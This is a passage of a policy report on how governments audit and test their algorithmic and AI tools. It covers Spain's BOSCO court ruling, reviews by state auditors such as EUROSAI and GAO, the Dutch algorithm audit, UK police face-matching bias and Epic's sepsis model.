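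In 2018 Civio, a non-profit that monitors Spanish public institutions, asked for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code. It said that the program wrongly refused some widows. The national transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, and two courts then sided with the government. The first judge thought the specification and test cases showed well enough how the program worked. The judge added that anyone wrongly refused could appeal, and that the legislation, not the software, made a decision lawful.

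In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo, 2025) overturned those decisions and ordered the government to give Civio the code. It held that a description of what a program is meant to do cannot show whether its instructions match the law. Applicants also have difficulty appealing a refusal when they don't know the reason for it, and an error in the program can affect many people at once.

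The government's security argument had some basis. BOSCO connects to databases that record disabilities and whether an applicant is a victim of gender-based violence, and the National Cryptologic Centre warned that releasing code makes any program's weaknesses more dangerous. The court accepted that there was some risk. But the warning applied to all software, so treating it as sufficient reason to withhold the code would have meant that nobody could ever see the code of a public program. The judges also thought outside scrutiny might improve security, and noted that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

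They gave the intellectual property argument less weight because the state owned BOSCO and was not competing in a market. They suggested that the government could reduce any remaining risk by requiring Civio to keep the code confidential or use it only for agreed purposes.

Civio (2025) writes that the ruling now applies to any algorithm public bodies use that affects citizens. The general principle that the state must be open about such programs does apply that widely, but the court said only that transparency may sometimes require access to the code. The court's reasoning on intellectual property would be weaker for a program that belongs to a private supplier. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reports that Civio is preparing new requests about algorithms used in social security and public employment services. The responses may show how far other authorities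 accept the ruling.

BOSCO is also simple enough that someone reading its code can compare each rule with the law. The code of a system built on a trained model reveals much less, because most of its behaviour depends on the weights, so an inspector would need to run it on many cases. The newer AI laws, however, don't cover programs like BOSCO. Both M-25-21 and the EU's AI Act leave out software that follows only rules written by people, so such a program could refuse thousands of households without falling under either.

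### The suppliers' case for secrecy

Private suppliers have better reasons for secrecy than the Spanish government did. A company may spend years working out which facts predict fraud, and a competitor that saw the result could copy it at little expense. Dishonest claimants could also change their answers if they knew what got a claim flagged.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court largely accepted a supplier's secrecy. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Its developer would not reveal how it weighted the facts about him. The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check those facts and the score had not decided the outcome. It also required future reports to warn judges that the weighting was secret, although this warning doesn't help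 a judge work out whether a particular score is wrong.

The two rulings differ partly because Spain owned BOSCO, while a company owned COMPAS, and partly because BOSCO's answer determined the outcome. I still put more weight on the Spanish court's reasoning, since a person can't effectively challenge a score without knowing how the tool produced it.

 Even so, neither court had to decide what happens when a public body cannot justify its decisions without revealing a supplier's secrets.

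In 2017, a federal judge in Texas considered a case against Houston's school district, which had used scores from a private company's secret software in deciding whether to dismiss teachers. The teachers argued that they could not check the scores for mistakes. The judge let their case continue, and wrote that if secrecy made the process unfair, the remedy was to end the policy, not to make the company reveal its secrets. A public body may therefore have to stop using a tool if the supplier won't disclose how it works.

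Courts and regulators can also look at secret material without publishing it. An Austrian woman was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data. If the company believed this would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

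Much of what the benefits office needs to know isn't really a trade secret. For example, a competitor couldn't rebuild the tool from its rate of wrong flags. Dishonest claimants might exploit the exact threshold for a flag, which is a good reason to keep it from the public, but not from an inspector who has agreed to keep it confidential. Canada's directive already allows for such an inspector. Elsewhere, the office would do best to put a right to this kind of inspection in its contract, since Civio had to wait seven years for a court to grant it access.

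## What have state auditors found about how agencies check their AI?

Most countries have a supreme audit institution, an independent state body that examines how the government spends money and runs its services. In the past few years, several of these bodies have looked at how agencies manage AI and found similar problems. Governments often lack a reliable list of the AI they use, few require a test for bias, and most have trouble finding specialists. But the auditors learned most of this by asking the agencies, and they rarely tested how often a tool was wrong.

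### Twelve European countries

The broadest of these reviews is *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the European association of supreme audit institutions. Each country's auditors examined their own government using shared questions, and Israel's State Comptroller coordinated the work and compared the answers. Besides Israel, the audit covered Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

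The work ran from May 2024 to December 2025. The auditors chose nine topics by vote: national strategy, budgets, regulation, infrastructure, data, information security, government projects, staff and skills, and language technology. They wrote 92 questions on these topics, though not every country could answer all of them. The questions were about how prepared governments were for AI, and the auditors did not test any tools for the comparison.

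The table gives some of the answers. EUROSAI mostly published percentages, so the counts come from those percentages and the number of countries that replied.

| What the auditors asked about each government | Yes | Countries that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Does it use outside companies for cloud services and computing? | 11 | 11 |
| Does its country's industry have a shortage of AI experts? | 9 | 9 |
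| Has it seen productivity gains from AI? | 7, and 1 in part | 9 |
| Does it have guidance on bias, discrimination and privacy? | 6 | 8 |
| Has it surveyed how different parts of government use AI? | 5 | 10 |
| Does it monitor and evaluate the results of AI projects? | Probably 4 | Probably 9 |
| Does it require security protocols and training for staff on AI projects? | 3 | 10 |
| Must developers check for bias before a public body uses a system? | 2 | 9 |

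Governments were much more likely to have guidance on bias than to require a check for it. Only one of the six governments that described how they handle such risks mentioned human oversight of decisions.

Seven governments reported productivity gains from AI, but only about four had a way to evaluate their AI projects. Some ministries may have measured the gains themselves, but the chapter on results doesn't give a percentage for any country, even though the auditors asked for one. EUROSAI concludes that governments are introducing AI faster than they are learning to prove that it works.

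Six governments named the measures they use to judge an AI project. Five listed productivity, workload or the use of resources, but only two listed accuracy, including false positives, and one listed security.

Using outside cloud companies is normal, and seven of the 11 governments also had a national cloud, so the two unanimous answers are less striking than they look. Five of nine governments also relied on an outside provider to develop language tools, such as software that transcribes speech in the national language, and only one did all the work itself.

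The summary describes the shortage of experts as universal, but only nine countries answered that question, and it asked about industry. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026), a summary by one of the participants, gives a more relevant figure. It reports that 92% of the countries, which would be 11 of the 12, named a shortage of specialists as the main obstacle to using AI. Seven of nine governments described training programmes, while three described efforts to recruit specialists or improve their pay and conditions. Training can help caseworkers use a tool sensibly, but it probably won't enable them to design a test of it.

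With so few countries, one different answer would change a percentage by about ten points. EUROSAI also doesn't name the two governments that require bias checks, so officials elsewhere can't easily ask them how the checks work.

### Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia

Some of the national audits in the appendix are more informative because the auditors questioned individual agencies. Lithuania's auditors surveyed 163 public bodies, including every ministry and municipality, and looked more closely at the 22 that said they were working on AI projects. Eighteen of the 22 did not identify or assess the risks of AI in those projects. None had carried out an impact assessment or had a plan for reducing the risks. Only one recorded where the data in its AI systems came from, and five had set requirements for the quality of that data.

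The bodies told the auditors that the risks mattered but that they had no method for managing them. Of the 22 bodies, 19 said national guidance was lacking. Nine had not put anyone in charge of their AI projects.

The ministry responsible for AI policy disagreed with some of this, and planned to regulate only what the EU's AI Act required, to avoid over-regulation. The auditors also criticised it for having no plan for future computing capacity. The ministry replied that computing was too expensive to plan for separately, so it added capacity when public bodies needed it for a particular project. That is a reasonable way to avoid buying machines nobody uses. The over-regulation argument is weaker, because the auditors had asked for practical guidance, which need not impose new duties.

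According to the National Audit Office of Lithuania, by April 2026 the government had drawn up a plan for computing capacity and begun training staff, and it expected to produce the guidance in 2026 or 2027. Some other changes, including a requirement for public bodies to consider AI risks in their cybersecurity assessments, are due between 2028 and 2030. A body that was already using an AI tool when the auditors reported in May 2025 could therefore use it for several years before having to consider those risks.

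Estonia's auditors found that the government did not know what AI it had. An official list contained more than 130 AI tools, but nobody had updated it for two or three years. Some of the tools were no longer in use, and several specialists doubted that others were AI. The auditors surveyed 58 large public organisations, and 48 replied. Twenty organisations had developed AI tools, and fewer than 30 tools were in active use. These included models used to detect tax fraud and one used to predict how likely an unemployed person is to find work within six months.

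The auditors concluded that most of the tools were still in testing and did not yet save much money, improve services or speed up decisions. One reason was that too few people understood AI well enough to be a "smart customer". The most widely used tool, a chatbot called Bürokratt, had cost more than €6 million and was used by ten organisations.

In Latvia, 62% of the institutions that used AI or planned to use it said they had assessed, or planned to assess, the risk of bias and other ethical problems. The figure combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how many had done an assessment. Seven institutions that used AI said it had made them more productive, and another eight were still planning to find out whether it had. The auditors acknowledged that they had set out to gather facts quickly, without drawing conclusions or making recommendations.

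North Macedonia's auditors report that the government's digital assistant, ADA, no longer works, partly because the government did not renew its contract with the company that maintained it. The government launched ADA in 2023 to answer questions about investing in the country. It cost €150,000.

### The American military

In October 2026, GAO reported on how the US Defense Department applies "Responsible AI", its policy for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. In 2021 it set out six priorities (which it calls tenets) for putting them into practice, and in 2022 it drew up a plan with 64 tasks.

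GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI use each. The examples included software that recognises targets and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results:

- Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use. The other seven said someone would.
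- Four said their offices had not identified the system's operational risks.

The four systems in the first result may still have been tested. A targeting system, for example, could have strict accuracy requirements that nobody had linked to the tenets. The uncertainty about monitoring is harder to excuse, because somebody has to arrange monitoring before a system goes into use, and the people answering for the system should know who that is.

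The department had made more progress in setting up oversight committees, which nine of the ten parts had created or begun to create. Seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight. GAO warned that its ten examples cannot show how common these problems are. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher.

The office in charge of the policy had filled only three of the ten authorised posts in its Responsible AI division by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished.

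Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities. During those months, four parts of the department had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Marine Corps said that tools for applying the policy were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force said that suppliers' models came with too little information about their data and algorithms, a complaint American cities have also made about their vendors.

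The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem. It had only partly agreed with an earlier GAO recommendation to set a timetable for working out who belongs to its AI workforce, and said it would need more money to finish that work. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further update.

The standard also changed during GAO's work. GAO surveyed the ten parts in the summer of 2025. In January 2026, the department issued a new strategy that called for faster adoption and for Responsible AI to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. An agency that writes its own criteria can pass an audit more easily by relaxing them. GAO can report such a change, but Congress would have to decide whether to allow it.

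### Taxes, Virginia and Britain

American departments also have inspectors general, who audit a department from within but are independent of its managers. The inspector general for tax examined the chatbots that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to answer taxpayers' questions. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect tax returns.

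*Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the IRS collected data on how well its chatbots performed, but the inspector general found the data unreliable. The agency therefore could not tell whether the chatbots were working properly. A survey that asked the IRS whether it monitored its chatbots would have recorded a yes and missed this problem.

A September 2026 report looked at the IRS's AI more broadly. The agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). It is under pressure to use more AI. It cut over a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its head now wants an "AI-first IRS" that gets more out of the remaining staff (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). Having fewer employees makes AI more attractive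 to an agency but can also leave fewer people to check the AI.

In October a state watchdog warned that Virginia's IT agency was "falling short" in its oversight of AI. The state had unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risks, according to Mirshahi (2026), *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*. Lithuania's agencies had described much the same gap. Without guidance, agencies have to invent their own methods for assessing risks, and careless ones can skip the assessment without clearly breaking a rule.

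Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023. Just over a third had put AI into use, and 70% said a lack of skills was a barrier. In a March 2025 report on AI in government, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. It also estimated that 28% of central government's computer systems were out of date. Old systems can make testing harder, because an office may struggle to extract the past cases it needs.

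The committee was also concerned that government had no systematic way to gather what departments learned from trials. Similarly, officials at four large US departments and agencies told auditors at GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons from buying AI, because their policies didn't require it. One agency may therefore sign a contract without testing rights even though another has already regretted doing so.

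### Can the auditors do this work?

State auditors have advantages over other inspectors because they don't depend on AI companies for money or access and can usually demand an agency's records. But their powers mostly don't extend beyond the agency. If a supplier never told the Air Force how its model works, an auditor won't find out, even with every document the Air Force holds about the model.

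Auditors also pay less attention to local government. In several of the 12 European countries, they can examine councils as well as ministries, but EUROSAI notes that parts of the audit concentrated on central government. Latvia's survey left out local government. Councils may need more scrutiny than ministries, since a small council is less likely to have anyone who can test an AI tool.

When auditors find a problem, they can normally only recommend a solution. In its defence report, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to finish carrying out earlier recommendations on AI. Some of Lithuania's changes will take up to five years. Public criticism may persuade a minister to act sooner, but it doesn't stop an agency from using a tool in the meantime.

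Auditors need the same scarce specialists as everyone else. The European participants held ten meetings during their project, with an introduction to AI tools for auditors, lectures by outside experts and talks by colleagues from Norway and Switzerland. The meetings were a sensible way to share knowledge, though they suggest that some participants were learning about AI as they audited it. The EUROSAI presidency writes in its foreword that auditors need the skills, methods and tools to audit AI with confidence.

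GAO is further ahead and has published a framework for auditing AI, which it says covers a system from its design to its monitoring in use. It also uses AI in its own work and expects to use more. GAO (2026) promises to review its strategy for doing so at least once a year. Its advice will be less convincing if it doesn't check its own tools as carefully as it asks other agencies to check theirs.

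The main weakness of these audits is that most relied on surveys, interviews and documents. For example, when GAO examined generative AI in the federal government, it used agencies' own inventories and the challenges they reported. The review covered 12 agencies but had inventories from only 11, because the Defense Department doesn't have to submit one. An earlier GAO review counted about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, also based on what agencies reported. Such lists can be very inaccurate, as Estonia's experience shows.

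Officials may exaggerate their successes or their problems. A manager who chose a tool has a reason to say it saves time, and a department that wants a larger budget has a reason to complain about a shortage of experts. But many answers made the agency look worse, and those admissions are probably reliable. The three military respondents who didn't know about monitoring could have guessed yes, and Lithuania's agencies admitted to doing hardly any risk assessment.

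An auditor could learn much more from a fairly small test. Suppose auditors took a random sample of 200 claims that the benefits tool had flagged and had someone who knows the rules decide each one again. At half an hour per claim, this would take 100 hours. If 146 of the 200 claims were sound, the auditors could be 95% confident that between about 67% and 79% of all flagged claims were sound. They would not learn how many bad claims the tool had missed, or why it made its mistakes. But they would have an estimate that the office might not have, and they could get it without seeing the supplier's code. GAO's defence review took two years, so the time this test takes can't be the main obstacle.

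Some auditors, including those in the Netherlands, have tested individual algorithms. Testing takes different skills from running a survey, and the results apply only to the algorithms the auditors choose. A survey covers many agencies at once and can identify those that have never tested any of their AI, which would help auditors decide where to test first.

### Which findings are most reliable?

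Three problems recur in audits by different people using different methods. Governments in Estonia, Lithuania and the United States lacked complete lists of their AI. Britain, Lithuania and the Defense Department lacked people to oversee it. Agencies also tended to adopt principles or set up committees before they arranged tests and monitoring. These problems are probably real and common, at least in the countries auditors have examined. The Baltic auditors worked from the same list of questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

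Other findings may depend more on what auditors look for. When the European auditors were asked what an AI strategy most needs to succeed, eight of the nine whose answers the report counts chose governance and management. Auditors with that view will naturally notice a missing strategy or charter. But these reports contain little evidence that a strategy leads to better checks. Agencies in Lithuania, which had no approved strategy, rarely assessed risks, but Estonia's list of AI tools was years out of date even though it had a strategy.

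None of the 92 European questions covered how often a tool made mistakes or whether an agency had ever rejected or withdrawn one after a test, so the answers can't show whether checks change decisions. An agency might have an excellent policy that nobody follows, or no policy but an analyst who tests everything.

A lack of reported problems is also weak evidence that AI projects are secure. Five of the six European governments that answered said their AI projects had had no cybersecurity incidents in the past year, and Latvia's institutions had not identified any either. The projects may have been secure, but most of the governments didn't require security training for the people running them, so incidents may have gone unnoticed.

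## What has independent testing of government AI tools revealed?

Independent testers have found serious faults in tools that police forces and hospitals were already using, usually without needing the code or model weights. Public bodies have responded in very different ways. Amsterdam abandoned a welfare model after a disappointing trial. British police switched their face-matching software to a fairer setting but soon switched back because the fairer setting gave them fewer leads.

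### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined individual algorithms, unlike most audits of how governments manage AI. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the court drew one up in 2021 after consulting many agencies. It then chose nine algorithms in use, based on their effect on citizens and businesses, the risk of misuse and the need to cover different areas of government. They ranged from software that sends traffic fines to the right address to a system that forecasts where crime will happen.

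The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three algorithms met all the requirements. One matches fines to vehicle registrations, one checks benefit payments, and one helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. People can lose their driving licence because of the last one, so an algorithm can meet the requirements even if it considerably affects people's lives.

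The other six failed for various reasons. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police had not checked their crime forecasts for bias. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photo quality correctly, and the court warned that this could lead to discrimination.

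Most of these findings concern an agency's control over its algorithm, not how often the algorithm was wrong. Nobody had checked whether the crime forecasts were biased. The identity office could have learned more from a simple test in which experienced staff judged a few hundred photographs of people with different skin tones and compared their answers with the algorithm's.

The minister responsible for digital government promised to work with the agencies on the problems. The court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the minister's plans. It also warned that withdrawing an algorithm has risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

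The audit did not lead to thorough checks across the government. A later review by the same court found 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, and about half lacked a proper risk assessment, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid such problems by testing a tool, Smart Check, before adopting it fully. The city built the model to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model was trained on past cases and used 15 pieces of information about each application. An employee then looked at the applications it picked out.

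The city's tests showed that the model was biased, so the city revised it and piloted it on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the project, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. MIT Technology Review reports that the city had found the model neither fair nor effective.

Much of this is public because Amsterdam was unusually open. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city responded to a records request from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw by giving them several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The reporters could therefore study the model without relying on the city's account.

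The city learned things from the pilot that its earlier tests had not shown, probably in part because old records partly reflect whom staff chose to investigate. The benefits office's past claims would have the same problem. Correcting a model's bias on such records doesn't guarantee that it will treat new applicants fairly.

Amsterdam had built its model and could see and change everything in it, but the city still could not make it work well enough. A council that buys a similar product would have less control and probably less time.

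### The police face search

British police can compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test says the database gained this feature in 2013 and an upgrade in 2021. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the test only in winter 2023.

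The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes what the testers did. The laboratory is Britain's national measurement institute. It used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited through acting agencies and the Police Cadets, and added one custody-style picture of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody images. It then ran two kinds of search:

- **The person is in the database.** In 3,513 searches, the testers submitted another photograph of a volunteer to see whether the software would find the right person.
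- **The person is not in the database.** In 3,914 searches, they left out the volunteer's own picture, so any match was false.

The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the police can set a threshold below which it doesn't show a match. The table gives the results at five thresholds. The last three columns show how often a search for someone who was not in the database produced a false match.

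| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all volunteers | False match, Black women | False match, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and did almost equally well for every group. A buyer who saw only that result would have thought the software nearly perfect. The laboratory found the bias when it searched for people who weren't in the database and counted the false matches for each group.

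The volunteers included only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% rate at a threshold of 0.80 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%. Even the low end is far above the 0.1% rate for white women.

A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, who is usually from the same demographic group as the person in the submitted picture. Each group's risk therefore depends partly on whose pictures the police submit. The laboratory adjusted its results to reflect the mix of people the police arrest. After this adjustment, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women accounted for 9% of the top-ranked false matches but only 1% of arrests. White men accounted for 29% of these false matches and 69% of arrests.

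Real searches may well produce more errors than the test did. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while the police often have to use blurred ones. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

### What the police did with the results

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

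That complaint is serious, since a missed match may leave a violent offender unidentified. But the number of possible matches is a poor measure of what the police lost. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 meant missing only about 7% more of the people who were in the database. Possible matches fell much more in real searches, which could mean that most of the lost matches were false, or that blurred photographs score badly even when the match is right. The police could have investigated a sample of the lost matches to find out which was true.

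The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces use, but it is probably about 0.80 or lower. According to the Home Office's own summary, the software at the setting police use finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that happened only at thresholds in this range, where at least one in ten searches for Black women who weren't in the database gave a false match.

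The public learned of the bias in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The Home Office replied that people, not software, decide whom to investigate. A trained operator reviews each possible match, and an investigator then has to look for other evidence. The laboratory did not test whether these checks work. Police inspectors later looked at them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. They found that some investigators didn't know that a match is not evidence, and some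 checked too little before acting on one. In a few cases, officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people they have questioned because of a false match.

### The replacement that passed

The Home Office handled the next face-matching software much better. It compared the bidders' products in its own test environment before choosing one from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory then tested that product before any force used it. According to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), the software has settings at which it is highly accurate and shows no significant difference between groups.

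The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new software as "without bias" and says forces can start to introduce it in 2027. This overstates the test result, which holds only at certain settings, and a test can miss small differences. The old software also had a setting with no false matches, and the police abandoned a higher threshold when it produced fewer leads. Whether the new software is fair in practice will depend on the setting the police choose and keep.

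The government also plans to require independent bias tests for any such technology that the police use. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. A watchdog outside the police with those powers might have been able to challenge the decision to lower the threshold in 2024, if it had known about it.

These tests took a long time at first. London's Metropolitan Police received money in August 2021 to test another company's face-matching software, and a contract followed at the end of that year (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The laboratory could then reuse the volunteers' photographs to test the database software, and it used a similar set for the replacement.

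### Accuracy and usefulness

A trial of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, showed that a tool can make very few mistakes and still achieve little. Rail police in London spent £320,000 on the trial and scanned more than 500,000 faces, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The technology produced one false match and did not directly lead to any arrests.

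Results elsewhere have been better. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before, but without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, it is hard to say how much of the fall the cameras caused. The difference in arrests may reflect the watchlists and camera locations as much as the software.

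Even the error rate can be disputed. Bot Mutiny also describes a trial in Western Australia in which police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and had nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert for every 153,000 faces scanned, or one for every 14 arrests. A civil liberties group objected to how the police had calculated their error rate. For a person the police stop, the most relevant figure is the share of alerts that are wrong.

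Essex Police identified possible problems with accuracy and bias in its live facial recognition and paused its use before the ICO came to audit the force, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### A sepsis warning in American hospitals

The best-known independent test of a hospital prediction tool examined a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, offers the model to hospitals. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

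They compared the model's scores with what later happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. At the threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. The model was of some use because it identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but staff would have had to deal with thousands of false alarms to find them.

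Epic had reported much better accuracy, with an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. This common measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Part of the gap probably came from different definitions of sepsis and of when it began. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* that the model did much worse when they counted only the predictions it made before doctors ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect a serious infection, so a model can look accurate by flagging patients they are already worried about.

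Epic objected that Wong and colleagues had not adjusted the model to local conditions, as hospitals are supposed to do. In 2022 it released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the 2021 figures don't show how well today's version works. But the objection supports local testing, since a hospital can only know whether it has adjusted a model well by checking the results on its own patients.

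Many hospitals use prediction models without testing them on their own data. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. They found that 65% used prediction models, and most of those hospitals got models from the supplier of their health records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

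Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger group or built their own models. A poor independent hospital is therefore more likely to depend on the supplier's figures, though its patients may differ most from those whose data the supplier used. The real rates of testing could be lower than reported, because hospitals described their own practices.

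### A chatbot for federal staff

The public knows much less about how the American government tests chatbots. GSA, the federal government's buying agency, has a safety team that tries to make commercial models misbehave. The team tests how well the models resist attacks and how likely they are to produce hate speech, FedScoop reports. GSA also runs USAi, a website where federal bodies can compare models before buying one.

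In September 2025 GSA agreed to let agencies buy Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for 42 cents per organisation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). A GSA official told FedScoop that the safety team had tested Grok for bias and looked for the cause of its safety problems. Another GSA office then allowed staff to use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines.

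GSA seems to have had limited confidence in Grok. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that GSA had kept Grok off USAi, largely because of safety concerns. Agencies could therefore buy it cheaply but couldn't compare it with its rivals on the government's test site. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and GSA has not published the number of tests, the failure rates or the version it compared with other models. GSA's tests may have been very good, but without those details a benefits office in another country could learn almost nothing from them.

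GSA says it also gave about 250 employees access to Google's Gemini chatbot for 90 days and studied how they used it. A study like this can show whether staff find a chatbot helpful, but someone still has to check whether its answers are right.

### How the cases compare

| Tool | In use before the independent test? | What the testers used | Did the builder's own figures show the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
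| Nine Dutch algorithms | Yes | Evidence of how each agency controlled its algorithm | Mostly not a matter of figures |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | In a pilot | Several versions of the model and the pilot results | Yes, in the city's early tests and again in its pilot |
| Police database search | Yes, for years | Searches on photographs with known answers | Not in the overall accuracy figure |
| Police replacement | No | Searches on photographs with known answers | No significant fault at the right settings |
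| Epic's sepsis model | Yes | The model's scores and patients' records | No, they were much more favourable |
| Grok | Apparently not in wide federal use | Prompts and answers | Unknown |

The timing of the tests made a large difference. Amsterdam and the Home Office tested products before depending on them, so they could reject a weak one or choose a better one. By the time police chiefs learned about the bias in the database search, forces were using the search for thousands of investigations a month, and even a partial restriction met strong resistance.

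Black-box access was enough to find the main faults in the face search and the sepsis model. In both cases the testers had a large set of cases with reliable answers, which was more useful than the code. The laboratory knew who was in each photograph, and the hospital knew who had later developed sepsis. A benefits office will find it harder to assemble such a set, because two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether a claim is sound.

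But sending inputs and reading outputs would not have revealed that Dutch agencies had lost track of who had access to their systems. It also can't explain why the face search misidentified Black women more often. A public body that wants to repair its own tool usually needs that explanation, though the Home Office didn't because it could buy a different product.

Suppliers' figures were a poor substitute for these tests, partly because they may describe a different version of the product. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were using 2020 software that its maker, Cognitec, had since updated several times. The police would therefore have learned little about their version from Cognitec's latest results.

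Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The independent test measured the problem more fully, and its publication made the bias much harder to ignore.

Nobody can tell from these cases what share of government tools are faulty. Journalists have mostly written about the worst ones, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund points out, and the Dutch court chose some algorithms because they were risky. A hospital that tests a model and finds it works has little reason to publish the result. Some failures also stay hidden, as the police bias did for more than a year. To estimate how common faults are, an auditor would have to test a random sample of tools and publish every result.

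## How do countries with little testing capacity of their own manage?

Most countries import their AI models and get most of their information about the models' safety from abroad. A ministry can read test results from richer countries, but those tests rarely use its citizens' languages or records, and the ministry has little influence over a foreign supplier. In Kenya and India, outsiders have found serious faults in public systems despite having limited access, but only after those systems had affected millions of people.

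### Institutes first, duties later

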